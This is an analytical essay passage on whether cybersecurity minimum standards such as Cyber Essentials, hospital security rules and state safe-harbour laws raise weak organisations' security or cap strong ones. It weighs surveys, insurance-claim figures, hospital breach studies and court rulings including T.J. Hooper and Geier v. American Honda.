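DSIT hired the consultancy Pye Tait for its evaluation, and in late 2023 the firm surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. About 76% of the holders said they had taken security measures beyond the five controls. The most common was adopting ISO 27001, and others included staff training and penetration tests.

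This is some evidence against a compliance ceiling, since most holders did more than the scheme requires. One very small organisation told the evaluators that it had set itself two days to install software fixes, when the scheme allows 14. DSIT lists the cost of changes and the burden of yearly renewal among the scheme's negative consequences, but doesn't mention firms giving up better security work. However, the 76% figure doesn't show how many of the extra measures were due to the scheme, or whether holders would have taken even more without it. Some of the measures may not have been extra, since one organisation DSIT quotes as an example now has procedures for installing fixes within 14 days, which the scheme already requires.

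The survey also asked holders how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never become certified. On a scale from 1 to 10, average answers ranged from 8.4 for secure configuration, user access and updates to 9.2 for firewalls. Taken literally, these answers mean the certificate made little difference to its holders.

There are good reasons not to take them literally. People easily convince themselves that they would have done something sensible anyway, and the same holders credited the scheme elsewhere in the survey, where, for example, 85% said it had improved their understanding of security risks. About half of the 33 organisations that gave follow-up interviews said certification had exposed weaknesses they didn't know about. A large company found 500 to 600 machines near or past the end of their supported life and said nobody would have been watching them without the scheme.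 An engineer who had set up his own small firm's security, and thought he was doing quite well, found "interesting holes" with a specialist's help.

These accounts are compatible with the high ratings if most organisations already had the obvious protections and the scheme made them fill the remaining gaps, without transforming their security. A firm can honestly say that it would have installed updates without a certificate, and still have missed an old computer in a back office.

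Many British firms appear to have larger gaps. DSIT cites a 2023 government survey in which only 20% of businesses reported having measures in all five areas, compared with 61% of large businesses. The certificate holders may therefore have been unusually careful before they applied, or they may be overestimating what they would have done. The evaluation can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure anyone's security before certification.

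Comparing certified and uncertified organisations in the survey cannot settle the question either. Pye Tait reached certificate holders mainly through the bodies that had certified them, and the number invited is unknown. It recruited most of the uncertified organisations by telephone, and 6% of those it called took part. Certificate holders were more worried about an attack (5.8 out of 10, against 3.7), but nearly everyone in both groups felt protected against simple attacks. DSIT thinks the uncertified organisations were probably overconfident. That is plausible, but the survey recorded opinions and did not test either group's systems.

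Of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and some organisations may have had good reasons for leaving a control out. Still, this fits how ISO 27001 works, since a firm chooses its own scope and controls. An organisation can manage risk better than its peers and still lack a basic protection, so a short list of compulsory controls can help some organisations that look like leaders.

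### Where the insurance figures come from

Politicians most often defend Cyber Essentials with a figure about insurance claims, and that figure has grown quickly. The NCSC (2022) reported that small and medium-sized firms with the certificate were 60% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. Its 2023 review put the reduction at 80%, according to DSIT. In September 2024, IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) put it at 92%. A month later the minister Feryal Clark, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, used this figure to argue that the government could now prove the scheme worked.

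Anne W traces the 92% to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a firm must be based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, have a turnover below £20 million, certify its whole organisation and ask for the cover. The policy pays up to £25,000 after a £1,000 excess and doesn't cover money stolen through cyber fraud. So if the certified firms in the comparison were those with this insurance, the figure describes small and medium-sized firms and a limited range of losses, and isn't evidence about banks or hospitals.

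It is less clear whom the insurer compared them with. DSIT describes the comparison group for the 80% figure as organisations with the same policy but no certificate. That would strengthen the comparison, since both groups would face the same excess and exclusions. But firms get the free cover only through certification, so the uncertified group must have got theirs another way, presumably by paying for it. The official statements omit how they got it, as well as the number of firms and claims in each group.

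Certified firms could make far fewer insurance claims even if the controls did nothing, because firms that pay for insurance may differ a great deal from firms that accept it free. Suppose 1,000 uncertified firms buy a policy because they hold valuable data or have had a recent scare. In a year, 4% of them suffer an incident and half of those firms claim, which makes 20 claims. Another 1,000 firms get certified and opt in to free cover. They are less attractive targets, so only 2% suffer an incident, and because many forget they are insured, only one in five of those firms makes a claim. That makes four claims, 80% fewer than the uncertified firms made.

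The comparison could instead understate the benefit of certification. Many firms seek it because they handle sensitive government data, which may make them more attractive to attackers. Claims are also a poor measure of how many incidents occur. Assured (2025), a cyber insurance publication, reports the government's observation that policyholders rarely claim even when they are eligible.

The rise from 60% to 92% could reflect a difference of a few claims rather than more effective controls. If certified firms would have made 25 claims at the other group's rate, then 10 actual claims would be a 60% reduction, five would be 80% and two would be 92%. The insurer may also have changed the comparison from year to year.

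The government can't check the 92% figure against its own records. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer from December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that his department knew which organisations were certified but not whether they had reported an incident. He cited the figure in the next sentence. In an earlier answer, published by Parallel Parliament, the government said it did not hold the number of insurance payouts either, because the insurance was a commercial arrangement. The controls probably prevent some claims, since prompt updates block real attacks, but the insurance figures can't show how many.

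St James's Place, a large British pensions and life company, offers slightly better evidence. It asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, which is independently tested, and its head of cyber security reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents. Because the company required the certificate, the result doesn't depend on careful firms choosing to apply. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have introduced other protections at the same time. The NCSC's account also doesn't give the number of incidents or the period over which they fell.

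### How few organisations are certified

Even an effective scheme can't lift organisations that don't join. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024) reports that just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. By October 2025 there were 54,678 live certificates, according to Narayan. Even if each belonged to a different organisation, they would cover only about 1% of those eligible.

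The smallest businesses are the least likely to be certified. In 2022–23 the scheme had certified about 31% of large British businesses, 13% of medium-sized ones and 4% of small ones, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. DSIT's evaluators thought these very small firms had the most to gain, because those without a certificate understood the risks least.

Firms' reasons for getting certified help to explain the pattern. In the DSIT survey, 35% of holders first sought the certificate mainly because a contract required it, 17% because a customer did, and only 16% to improve their security. Such requirements can therefore bring in firms that would never have volunteered, as a minimum standard needs to do. But they don't reach a village accountant with no government contracts and no large customers.

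The scheme may also help organisations that never join. In the same survey, 13% of uncertified organisations had used its free guidance to improve their security. Comparing certified with uncertified organisations therefore understates the effect of the controls, because some of the uncertified group had adopted some of them.

### Weak and strong hospitals

None of the Cyber Essentials evidence separates results for organisations that started out weak from results for those that started out strong. A study of American hospitals comes closer. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) divided 243 hospitals by operational maturity, meaning roughly how well developed their security work was.

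Following the rules may reduce a hospital's breaches, but a breach may also lead managers to tighten compliance or admit that it was poor. A simple correlation would mix these effects, so Kwon and Johnson estimated both at once with a set of equations.

Compliance significantly improved security in the less mature hospitals. It had no effect on security in the mature ones, although breaches there damaged compliance. Kwon and Johnson infer that the mature hospitals were motivated more by security itself, and the others more by the need to comply.

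Supporters of minimum standards would hope for this pattern, in which the weaker hospitals gained and the stronger ones apparently lost nothing. In the threshold model, the weaker hospitals correspond to the laggard that moves up to 5, and the stronger ones to the leader that stays at 6. If there had been a compliance ceiling, security would have been worse at the mature hospitals that complied most, and Kwon and Johnson didn't find that.

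The study measured compliance as hospitals perceived it, so a hospital with an optimistic manager could appear more compliant than it was. Because the study estimated two effects at once, its results also depend on assumptions about which factors influence compliance but not breaches, or the reverse. And with 243 hospitals split by maturity, the study could have missed a modest effect, good or bad, at the strong ones.

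A later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), examined hospitals' attestations that they were making "meaningful use" of electronic health records. The American government asked for these attestations because it wanted hospitals to adopt the records. The security requirement was fairly light. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide to the equivalent rule for physicians by the software vendor SOAPware, describes a yes-or-no statement that the practice had analysed its security risks and corrected the deficiencies it found.

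Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, and compared how breaches changed over time. Hospitals that attested to the first stage had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by staff.

The early fall in outside breaches suggests that even a light requirement can prompt some useful work. Preparing a risk analysis might lead a hospital to close an obvious security gap, but it can close that gap only once. The lack of further improvement may mean that hospitals stopped after they attested, but the same pattern would appear if they had simply fixed the easiest problems first. The scheme acted as a ceiling only if hospitals would have kept improving without it.

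The rise in accidental breaches is probably a side effect of the new records. Staff learning a new system can send a file to the wrong person, and a computer may log a mistake that nobody would have noticed on paper. Because hospitals adopted the records and attested to their security as part of the same programme, the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

### What changes from year to year

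The UK government's longitudinal survey interviews many of the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities every year. In its fifth wave, in 2025, 30% of businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier. Among charities, the share rose from 19% to 28%. These figures are self-reported, and organisations did not need to hold a certificate to say they adhered.

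Tracking the same organisations over time shows more movement than these totals suggest. Between their first and second interviews, organisations took up at least one of three standards (Cyber Essentials, Cyber Essentials Plus or ISO 27001) at a rate of 31% and dropped out at a rate of 20%. If the losses are real, many organisations reach the minimum standard and then fall below it again. Some of the movement may be noise, because the second interview may be with a different manager who knows less about the standards.

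Organisations that had suffered a damaging incident were more likely to have improved on all five controls by the second interview. Those with no incident or only a minor one showed no clear change. Damaging incidents evidently push some weak organisations to improve without a certificate, and researchers can mistake this improvement for an effect of certification. Of the organisations that had a damaging incident before their first interview, 43% reported none before the second. If a group of firms all sought certificates straight after an attack, many would avoid a damaging incident the following year even if the certificates had no effect.

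### How to test the effect

The case that baseline standards improve security at weak organisations is moderately strong. The controls address common attacks, certification alerts managers to forgotten machines and open ports, and the study of 243 hospitals found a benefit where security was least developed. The size of the benefit is unknown, and the 92% figure is not an estimate of it. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a report by Oxford researchers, goes further and argues that nobody can yet verifiably measure the value of complying with such standards. That underestimates what a good experiment could do.

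DSIT's evaluators considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, but chose to compare certified and uncertified organisations instead, partly because it was quicker. A before-and-after survey would have been better, but it still would not have separated the effect of the certificate from the effect of whatever made firms apply for it.

A lottery would solve that problem. The government already pays for some small charities, law firms and technology companies to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and had helped 554 organisations by 2025. If more apply than it can fund, it could choose among them at random and offer the rest a place two years later. Testers who didn't know which applicants had won could then scan both groups' systems for unpatched software and other basic flaws, just as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings.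 A trial that counted only serious incidents would need more organisations than one that scanned for flaws. If 10% of uncertified organisations had a serious incident each year and certification halved that, the trial would need about 430 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The lottery would measure the effect on small firms that want help, which may respond differently from firms whose customers require them to get certified. A large buyer could measure the effect of a requirement by introducing it in stages and choosing at random which suppliers go first. St James's Place had enough firms in its network to do this. Several British banks agreed in 2024 to explore a bigger role for Cyber Essentials in checking their suppliers, so they may soon be able to do the same.

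Either trial should record each firm's security at the start and report results for weak and strong firms separately. It should also measure work outside the five controls, such as staff training and plans for recovering from an attack. Some of a bank's suppliers would already do much more than Cyber Essentials requires, and a staged introduction would show whether they kept doing it.

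## Do capable organisations stop once they comply?

No such trial seems to have taken place, so the evidence on capable organisations comes from a survey of security staff, studies of American hospitals, and testimony from banks and other regulated firms. It contains few signs of capable organisations cutting back to the minimum. There is somewhat better evidence that rules take up time staff would otherwise spend on other protective work.

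### What forty security professionals reported

In *Above and Beyond*, the 2022 survey of 40 American security professionals, 37 said their employer had added security measures that its standards didn't require. Only ten participants thought compliance was enough for baseline security, and seven of those ten were among the 37. Half of the participants worked at organisations with more than 1,000 staff. Participants listed 300 extra measures in total, or seven to eight each. The most common were multi-factor authentication, mentioned by 32 participants, and software that monitors laptops and servers for suspicious activity, mentioned by 26.

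Security incidents were the most common reason for going beyond compliance. Twenty-one participants mentioned a past incident without being asked about breaches. Twenty said that budgets affected what they added, and 16 relied on outside experts or vendors' marketing. Five complained that executives had chosen products without consulting technical staff, while eight managers said they had acted on their technicians' suggestions.

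One participant's employer stopped at the compliance minimum for a while. It did not "embrace complementary measures" and adopted some only after several incidents. Without a standard, it might have had even less protection.

Success can also make security harder to fund. One participant remarked that a team with perfect security would lose part of its budget to someone who needed it more. A clean audit could have the same effect if a finance director takes it as proof that no more work is needed.

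Eleven participants described extra measures that achieved little or nothing because of poor management. One organisation paid a six-figure sum for intrusion detection systems that never left storage. Three lost money on threat hunting (searching a network for attackers who have already got in) because they hired unqualified people and didn't understand their own networks. A count of extra measures therefore overstates how much extra security these organisations had.

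The researchers recommend that standards require organisations to document and manage their extra measures, and that auditors check whether they do. This might prevent some waste, but it could also discourage cautious managers from adding any, as with the optional controls in PCI DSS.

The figure of 37 out of 40 is probably too high for organisations in general. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists, social media and participants' recommendations, and people who care about security were more likely to reply. Participants also judged for themselves what counted as going beyond a standard. The researchers checked many of these answers and agreed with nearly all, but some standards are too vague to check answers against. For example, 33 participants used the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a guide from the American government's standards agency. It recommends authentication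 that suits the risk, so it's unclear whether multi-factor authentication goes beyond it.

The survey is decent evidence that most of these organisations didn't stop at the minimum, but even a perfect count couldn't show whether they would have done more without the standards, because a leader can cut back and still exceed the minimum, as in the threshold model. The same is true of the finding that 76% of Cyber Essentials holders reported doing more than the scheme requires.

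### Security spending under a mandate

Extra security spending might also do less good when a law pushes organisations to spend. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared investments that healthcare organisations made before a breach (proactive) with those made after one (reactive). It used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of a breach at any given time. The data covered 2,386 American hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's account in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Hospitals that invested proactively had fewer breaches and got better protection for their money than those that invested reactively.

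Proactive investment had a weaker effect under external regulatory pressure. When investment was measured in dollars, each unit of proactive spending was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower where no law imposed this pressure, and only about 1% lower where one did. Managers may buy whatever the law requires instead of working out which attacks they face.

But the law itself was associated with far fewer breaches. The table shows the breach rates that Kwon and Johnson's estimates imply for three hospitals with no reactive spending, indexed to 100 for a hospital with no proactive spending and no law. The spending levels are illustrative.

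| Proactive spending | Breach rate without the law | Breach rate with the law | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 21 | 79% |
| 10 units | 66 | 19 | 71% |
| 30 units | 29 | 16 | 45% |

The biggest spender gains least from the law, but it still has fewer breaches with the law than without it. So the result that makes proactive spending look less effective under a law also makes the law look most useful to hospitals that spend little. (At high enough spending, the formula would predict more breaches with the law than without it.) The reductions are too large to take at face value, because hospitals under regulatory pressure may have differed from the others in many ways.

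The average effect could have weakened without any hospital benefiting less from its security technology. Suppose 100 hospitals buy the technology voluntarily and cut their breach risk by 40%. A law then makes another 100 hospitals buy the same technology, but they use it carelessly and cut their risk by only 10%. The average reduction falls from 40% to 25%, although the first group still gets its full 40%. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for self-selection, but it may not remove this problem. The weakening could also be due to chance, since the estimate is only about 1.9 times its standard error.

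### Hospitals that adopt technology for show

The careless hospitals in that example resemble what *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) calls symbolic adopters, which take up technology mainly to look responsible to regulators and the public. Substantive adopters, by contrast, build it into their daily work. The study combined records on more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 with records of 938 breaches, and counted how many of about ten security technologies each hospital used.

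The researchers could not infer a hospital's motives from a list of its software, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the years. It rose steeply in one group and stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the other. Hospitals in the steeply rising group tended to be smaller, older, run for profit and slower to take up new technology, which fitted the researchers' idea of a symbolic adopter. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the flat group, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

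Neither group clearly gained from buying more security technology. Among symbolic adopters, the chance of a breach rose faster at hospitals that had more of it. Among substantive adopters, hospitals with more technology started out with a higher chance of a breach, and the gap didn't close. This may be because attackers prefer hospitals with more to protect, or because hospitals with better tools notice more breaches. Angst and colleagues see a benefit in substantive adoption because breaches stopped rising, though they didn't fall.

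The comparison between the groups is partly circular because the model used hospitals' breach records to assign them to groups. A group of hospitals with rising breaches will naturally look bad. If the model is right, symbolic adopters also made up at most about one hospital in 20. Their estimated chance of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, yet only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year.

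A small hospital with little money and neglected software is more likely to be a weak performer that complies only on paper than a capable one that relaxed once it complied. The study also can't show how regulation changed either kind of hospital, because the same federal security rule covered them all.

The finding that buying technology isn't enough may hold outside healthcare. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 listed American firms for eight years and concluded that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless the firm is also more aware of threats and how to counter them.

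### How much time does compliance take?

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from a survey of large financial institutions. *Enhancing Cybersecurity by Eliminating Inconsistent Regulations* (Warren, 2024) described the survey to a congressional subcommittee in July 2024. Warren works for the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. At several firms, security teams spent more than 70% of their time on regulatory compliance, and their heads of security spent 30% to 50%. Several banks had paused or slowed new projects, or preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they resolved government examiners' findings. Others kept to their timetables by having staff work exceptionally long hours, and some of those staff burned out or left.

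The delayed projects are better evidence than the percentages, because they are specific security work that banks planned and then postponed for compliance. Still, if an examiner has found a serious weakness, fixing it first may be the right decision. A delay is also less harmful than a cancellation. Warren didn't say how many banks had delayed projects, and was asking Congress to reduce overlapping rules, which gave the institute a reason to choose striking examples.

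Other industries have similar complaints. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, spoke with 12 industry representatives for *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). Two to four of them said compliance took more than half their staff's time, and a similar number said firms often moved security experts from dealing with threats to compliance tasks. At a later discussion with seven representatives (GAO, *Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2026), three or four said compliance left less time for responding to incidents or strengthening systems.

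These figures may not be typical. *The Personal Impact of Compliance on CISOs in 2025*, by the software company Splunk, reports a survey in which only 29% of heads of security said they spent extensive time on regulatory activities. Board members thought it was more common, at 42%.

Even if security staff spend a high percentage of their time on compliance, that doesn't prove compliance has displaced other security work. If a bank had ten security staff before a set of rules arrived and still has ten, spending 70% of their time on compliance leaves the equivalent of three people for everything else. If the rules led the bank to expand the team to 40, the same percentage leaves 12, which is more than the whole original team. Such an expansion is realistic, since a few of the representatives at GAO's 2025 discussions said it had been difficult to get executives to invest in security before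 federal rules arrived. Some compliance work, such as removing former employees' accounts, is also security work that a good team would do anyway.

Multitask theory predicts that checked work will displace unchecked work when the same people do both. Warren described this arrangement at banks, where the same staff often answer requests from several regulators. Only 30% of the documents that banks prepared for one examination could be reused in another.

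Work caused by conflicting rules has little security value. Hinchman (2024), testifying for GAO, described four federal agencies that required different security settings from American states, such as the number of failed log-ins before a user is locked out. Slightly more than half of the state officials surveyed said the conflicts had greatly or very greatly increased the staff time they needed. If the agencies agreed on one setting, they would free some of that time without lowering the minimum.

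Audits can also affect when organisations fix weaknesses. *Above and Beyond* cites earlier work reporting that organisations spend a lot of time preparing for an audit, then tend to neglect its findings until the next one approaches. A weakness found in March might therefore stay open until the following February, giving attackers more time to exploit it, even if the organisation spends as many hours on repairs as it would have without the audit. This delay is a different problem from stopping at the minimum.

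### Employees have limits as well

Organisations also depend on employees being willing to follow security rules. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort a rule took against the benefit they saw for themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a threshold and then comply less, and that companies should therefore manage employees' willingness to comply as carefully as money.

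Suppose an accountant will tolerate 15 minutes of security chores a day and already has 12. A new standard adds five more. The accountant now has to skip something, probably a chore that nobody checks. If that chore was a precaution the company had added voluntarily, the standard has weakened better practice even though the company's written policy hasn't changed.

A standard could plausibly hold back a careful company like this, but nobody seems to have tested it by interviewing staff before and after certification. A later study, *Comply or die is dead*, analysed interviews about why 126 employees broke their organisations' policies. The employees felt that security conflicted with productive work. This fits the idea of a limited budget, but any security rule could cause that conflict, whether or not an outside standard requires it.

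### Cutting back or getting less

The earlier study by Kwon and Johnson found no sign that compliance harmed security at mature hospitals, and nearly all the survey participants said their employers went beyond what their standards required. This evidence makes a widespread compliance ceiling in security unlikely, though one could still exist at particular organisations.

It's more plausible that leading organisations keep doing more than the standard requires but benefit less from the extra work, or benefit later. The banks' delayed projects are the best evidence. The hospital spending results are weaker evidence, because reluctant newcomers or chance could explain them. Outsiders would struggle to spot this loss, since the organisation would pass its audits and still look better than its peers.

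No published study seems to have measured organisations' security work outside a standard before and after the standard applied to them, and compared the change with the change at similar organisations the standard never covered. Time spent on compliance is a poor substitute, because a team that has grown can spend more time on compliance without doing less of its other work. A software company preparing for its first SOC 2 audit could list its planned security projects and record which it later finished, delayed or dropped. Researchers would need the same records from companies with no audit coming, because security teams delay and drop projects for many other reasons.

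## When does the law treat compliance as enough?

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two barges sank off the New Jersey coast. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, at least three of them after their masters received a forecast. The radio forecast on the evening before the two tugs passed the breakwater was worse still, but their masters missed it because their radios were broken. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

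Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces much of the 1932 appeal judgment in which Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one company on their coast had equipped its tugs with them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. A good radio was cheap by then, and reliable if maintained. He also thought some precautions so important that a firm can't excuse omitting them even if every other firm omits them too. He didn't have to go that far in this case, because one company had fitted radios and a court could say that it was right and the others "too slack".

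On this reasoning, a leading firm's practice becomes evidence against firms that lag behind, and a firm that only copies its competitors can't be sure of winning in court. *Hooper* was about custom. Whether a firm can rely on a written standard is a separate question, and the answer affects how much reason the firm has to exceed it.

### Evidence of care, but not proof

In most American courts, breaking a safety regulation is enough to make a firm negligent, but a firm that complies can still be held liable. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that a jury can usually take compliance into account, but can still find a manufacturer negligent if a reasonable one would have taken more precautions. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes the same traditional rule for claims that a product's design was defective.

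States differ in how much weight they give compliance. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) barred evidence of compliance from product liability cases. The usual argument for excluding it is that strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful its maker was. Texas, by contrast, has what the Texas Supreme Court calls a "statutory rebuttable presumption of nonliability" for designs that meet federal safety standards. An injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the federal standard was inadequate.

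Compliance is usually not a complete defence, so a firm that exceeds the standard can still reduce its liability by preventing more accidents. This gives firms a reason not to treat the standard as a ceiling, which a complete defence would remove.

### Safe harbours for security programmes

Several American states have moved some way towards a complete defence for data breaches. Ohio passed the first well-known such law in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business facing a claim that poor security caused a breach can defend itself by proving that it had a written security programme, followed it, and reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include ISO's 27000 family, FedRAMP and several guides from NIST. Hospitals, banks and other regulated firms can rely on the security rules for their own sector.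 PCI DSS counts only if the business also conforms to another listed framework, which is sensible because PCI DSS mainly protects card data.

The defence covers only tort claims, which are claims for wrongful harm outside a contract. A customer can still sue for breach of contract, and the law gives no defence against a regulator's fine. When a framework changes, the business has one year to comply with the new version. The security it must have depends on its size, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and its resources, so a small charity doesn't need the same protections as a bank.

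A written programme shouldn't be enough in Ohio, because a business must also comply with it. The law doesn't make a certificate sufficient either, although an ISO 27001 certificate with a suitable scope might help to persuade a judge.

Texas followed in 2025 with a much narrower law, which Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* describes as modelled on those of states like Ohio and Utah. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and only from exemplary damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees face simplified requirements, such as password policies and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 must meet a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation,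 and those with 100 to 249 must conform to a full framework. Another clause appears to require every programme to conform to a full framework, which leaves some doubt about whether the lighter requirements are enough for the smaller businesses. The accepted frameworks include SOC 2, even though a company audited under SOC 2 largely writes its own controls.

The two laws could affect a firm's security differently. Take, as an example, a hypothetical firm that already conforms to a listed framework and has a 4% chance of a breach each year. A breach would cost it $1 million in repairs and lost business, plus $2 million in tort damages, of which $300,000 would be exemplary. Extra monitoring would cost $50,000 a year and halve the chance of a breach.

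| Law | Cost of a breach to the firm | Yearly saving from extra monitoring | Does it pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $3 million | $60,000 | Yes |
| Texas | $2.7 million | $54,000 | Yes |
| Ohio | $1 million | $20,000 | No |

With Ohio's defence, the firm stops at the framework, which is a compliance ceiling. But the defence also gives a firm that hasn't yet reached the framework a strong incentive to do so. If that firm would also have a 4% chance of a breach once it conformed, the defence would be worth $80,000 a year to it, compared with $12,000 for the Texas protection. The stronger protection therefore does more to bring firms up to the framework, but also more to discourage them from going beyond it.

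The example assumes that the firm can count on the defence, but a judge will decide whether it "reasonably" conformed only after something has gone wrong, so a cautious firm may do more than the framework requires. The Texas protection may also add less than it appears to, because exemplary damages in Texas generally require fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a firm with a working security programme is already unlikely to be grossly negligent. If tort damages are only a small part of what a breach costs, neither law will change much.

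The effect on real firms is hard to measure. Researchers could compare breaches or security budgets in Ohio and a neighbouring state before and after 2018, but firms in the neighbouring state may also benefit from Ohio's defence, because it applies to any claim under Ohio law or in an Ohio court, wherever the business is based. In Texas, researchers could compare firms just below and just above 250 employees, but they would have to check for firms that stay small to keep the protection. The limit on exemplary damages may also be too weak an incentive to show up in the data.

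### When national law bars stricter rules

A state court can usually hold a firm to more than a federal minimum, but not if federal law pre-empts (overrides) the state-law claim. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the scope of pre-emption in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had driven a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seat belts, but the car had no airbag. A 1984 federal standard required manufacturers to fit "passive restraints", such as airbags or automatic belts, in only some of their 1987 cars, and Honda had complied. Geier argued that Honda was still negligent for not fitting an airbag.

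Geier could cite the law under which the Department of Transportation wrote the standard, which provides that compliance "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". The Court agreed that this clause protects lawsuits seeking more safety than a federal minimum, such as a claim that a car should have had antilock brakes, which wouldn't conflict with the minimum standard for braking. But it ruled by five votes to four that the passive restraint standard wasn't a minimum, because the department had deliberately chosen a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, starting with 10% of 1987 cars.

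The department's reasons are a serious argument for a temporary ceiling. Drivers had rebelled against an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until they buckled up, and officials feared the same reaction to compulsory airbags. A mix of devices would show which worked best and give manufacturers time to make airbags safer and cheaper. Juries would have undermined this plan by requiring airbags in every car. Geier and the dissenting judges thought the department simply wanted as many airbags as possible, as soon as possible. If so, her lawsuit would have supported the standard.

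In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court limited the effect of *Geier*. A later version of the same standard let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. Thanh Williamson, a passenger in a Mazda minivan, died while wearing a lap belt, and the Court allowed her family's claim to go ahead. A regulation that gives manufacturers a choice pre-empts a lawsuit only if keeping that choice open was an important aim of the regulation.

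With floor pre-emption, federal law overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. The Clean Water Act works this way, according to ChangeLab Solutions, and states have set stricter limits on water pollution than the federal ones. Ceiling pre-emption also stops states from requiring more. William Buzbee, in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), prefers to call this a "unitary federal choice", because one institution decides, at one time, how much protection is enough. If that institution is badly informed, slow to act or influenced by the industry, no state legislature or jury can correct it. Supporters of ceilings reply that a single rule lets manufacturers plan. The same dispute arises over proposals to pre-empt state AI laws.

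A ceiling of this kind differs from a compliance ceiling. Honda could have put an airbag in every Accord in 1987 without breaking any rule. Pre-emption removed one reason to do so, the risk of losing a lawsuit, but left others, such as attracting safety-conscious buyers. Whether firms then stop at the federal level depends on how strong the other reasons are. The 2000 *Geier* ruling can hardly have delayed airbags, since federal law already required them in all new cars by then. Buzbee's argument is about how institutions behave and doesn't measure what firms did.

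### Three levels in German law

Defining the legal duty by current practice can also keep a minimum from becoming a stopping point, because the duty rises when practice improves. German law has three versions of this duty, which the country's highest court set out in a case about a nuclear reactor.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which required a reactor's builder to take every necessary precaution in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology" but did not list the precautions. A farmer who lived within a mile of the planned fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar had sued to stop it, and a lower court had doubted that parliament could regulate something so dangerous in such vague terms. The Constitutional Court also compared three phrases that a legislature might use.

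The least demanding standard is "generally recognised technical rules". A court applying it only has to find out what most practitioners think, but majority opinion lags behind new technology. The "state of the art" is stricter, because a measure can qualify before most practitioners have accepted it, and courts have to work harder to establish the facts. The Atomic Energy Act's standard, the "state of science and technology", is the strictest. The German environment ministry (BMUV) adds in *Constitution and laws* that if science shows a precaution to be necessary and engineers can't yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence. They can accept only the remaining risk that lies beyond the limits of human knowledge.

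Staff logins can illustrate the three levels, though a court might classify these measures differently. Requiring a password and a code sent to a phone is now a generally accepted rule. Physical security keys are on sale, work well and resist phishing better, but they are less common, so they are closer to the state of the art. A method that exists only in a research paper would matter only at the highest level. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, describes how measures move between levels over time. They start in research, become state of the art when they reach the market, become accepted rules as they spread, and drop out when experts lose confidence in them.

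Schmitz also notes that German law presumes that published technical standards match the generally accepted rules, unless someone proves otherwise. A firm certified against such a standard has therefore shown that it meets the lowest of the three levels, but it may still fall short of the state of the art. In practice the gap may be smaller. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, tells operators of critical infrastructure that they can work out the state of the art from existing national and international standards, or from measures that others have tested successfully. An operator that relies only on the standards could end up meeting only the generally accepted rules.

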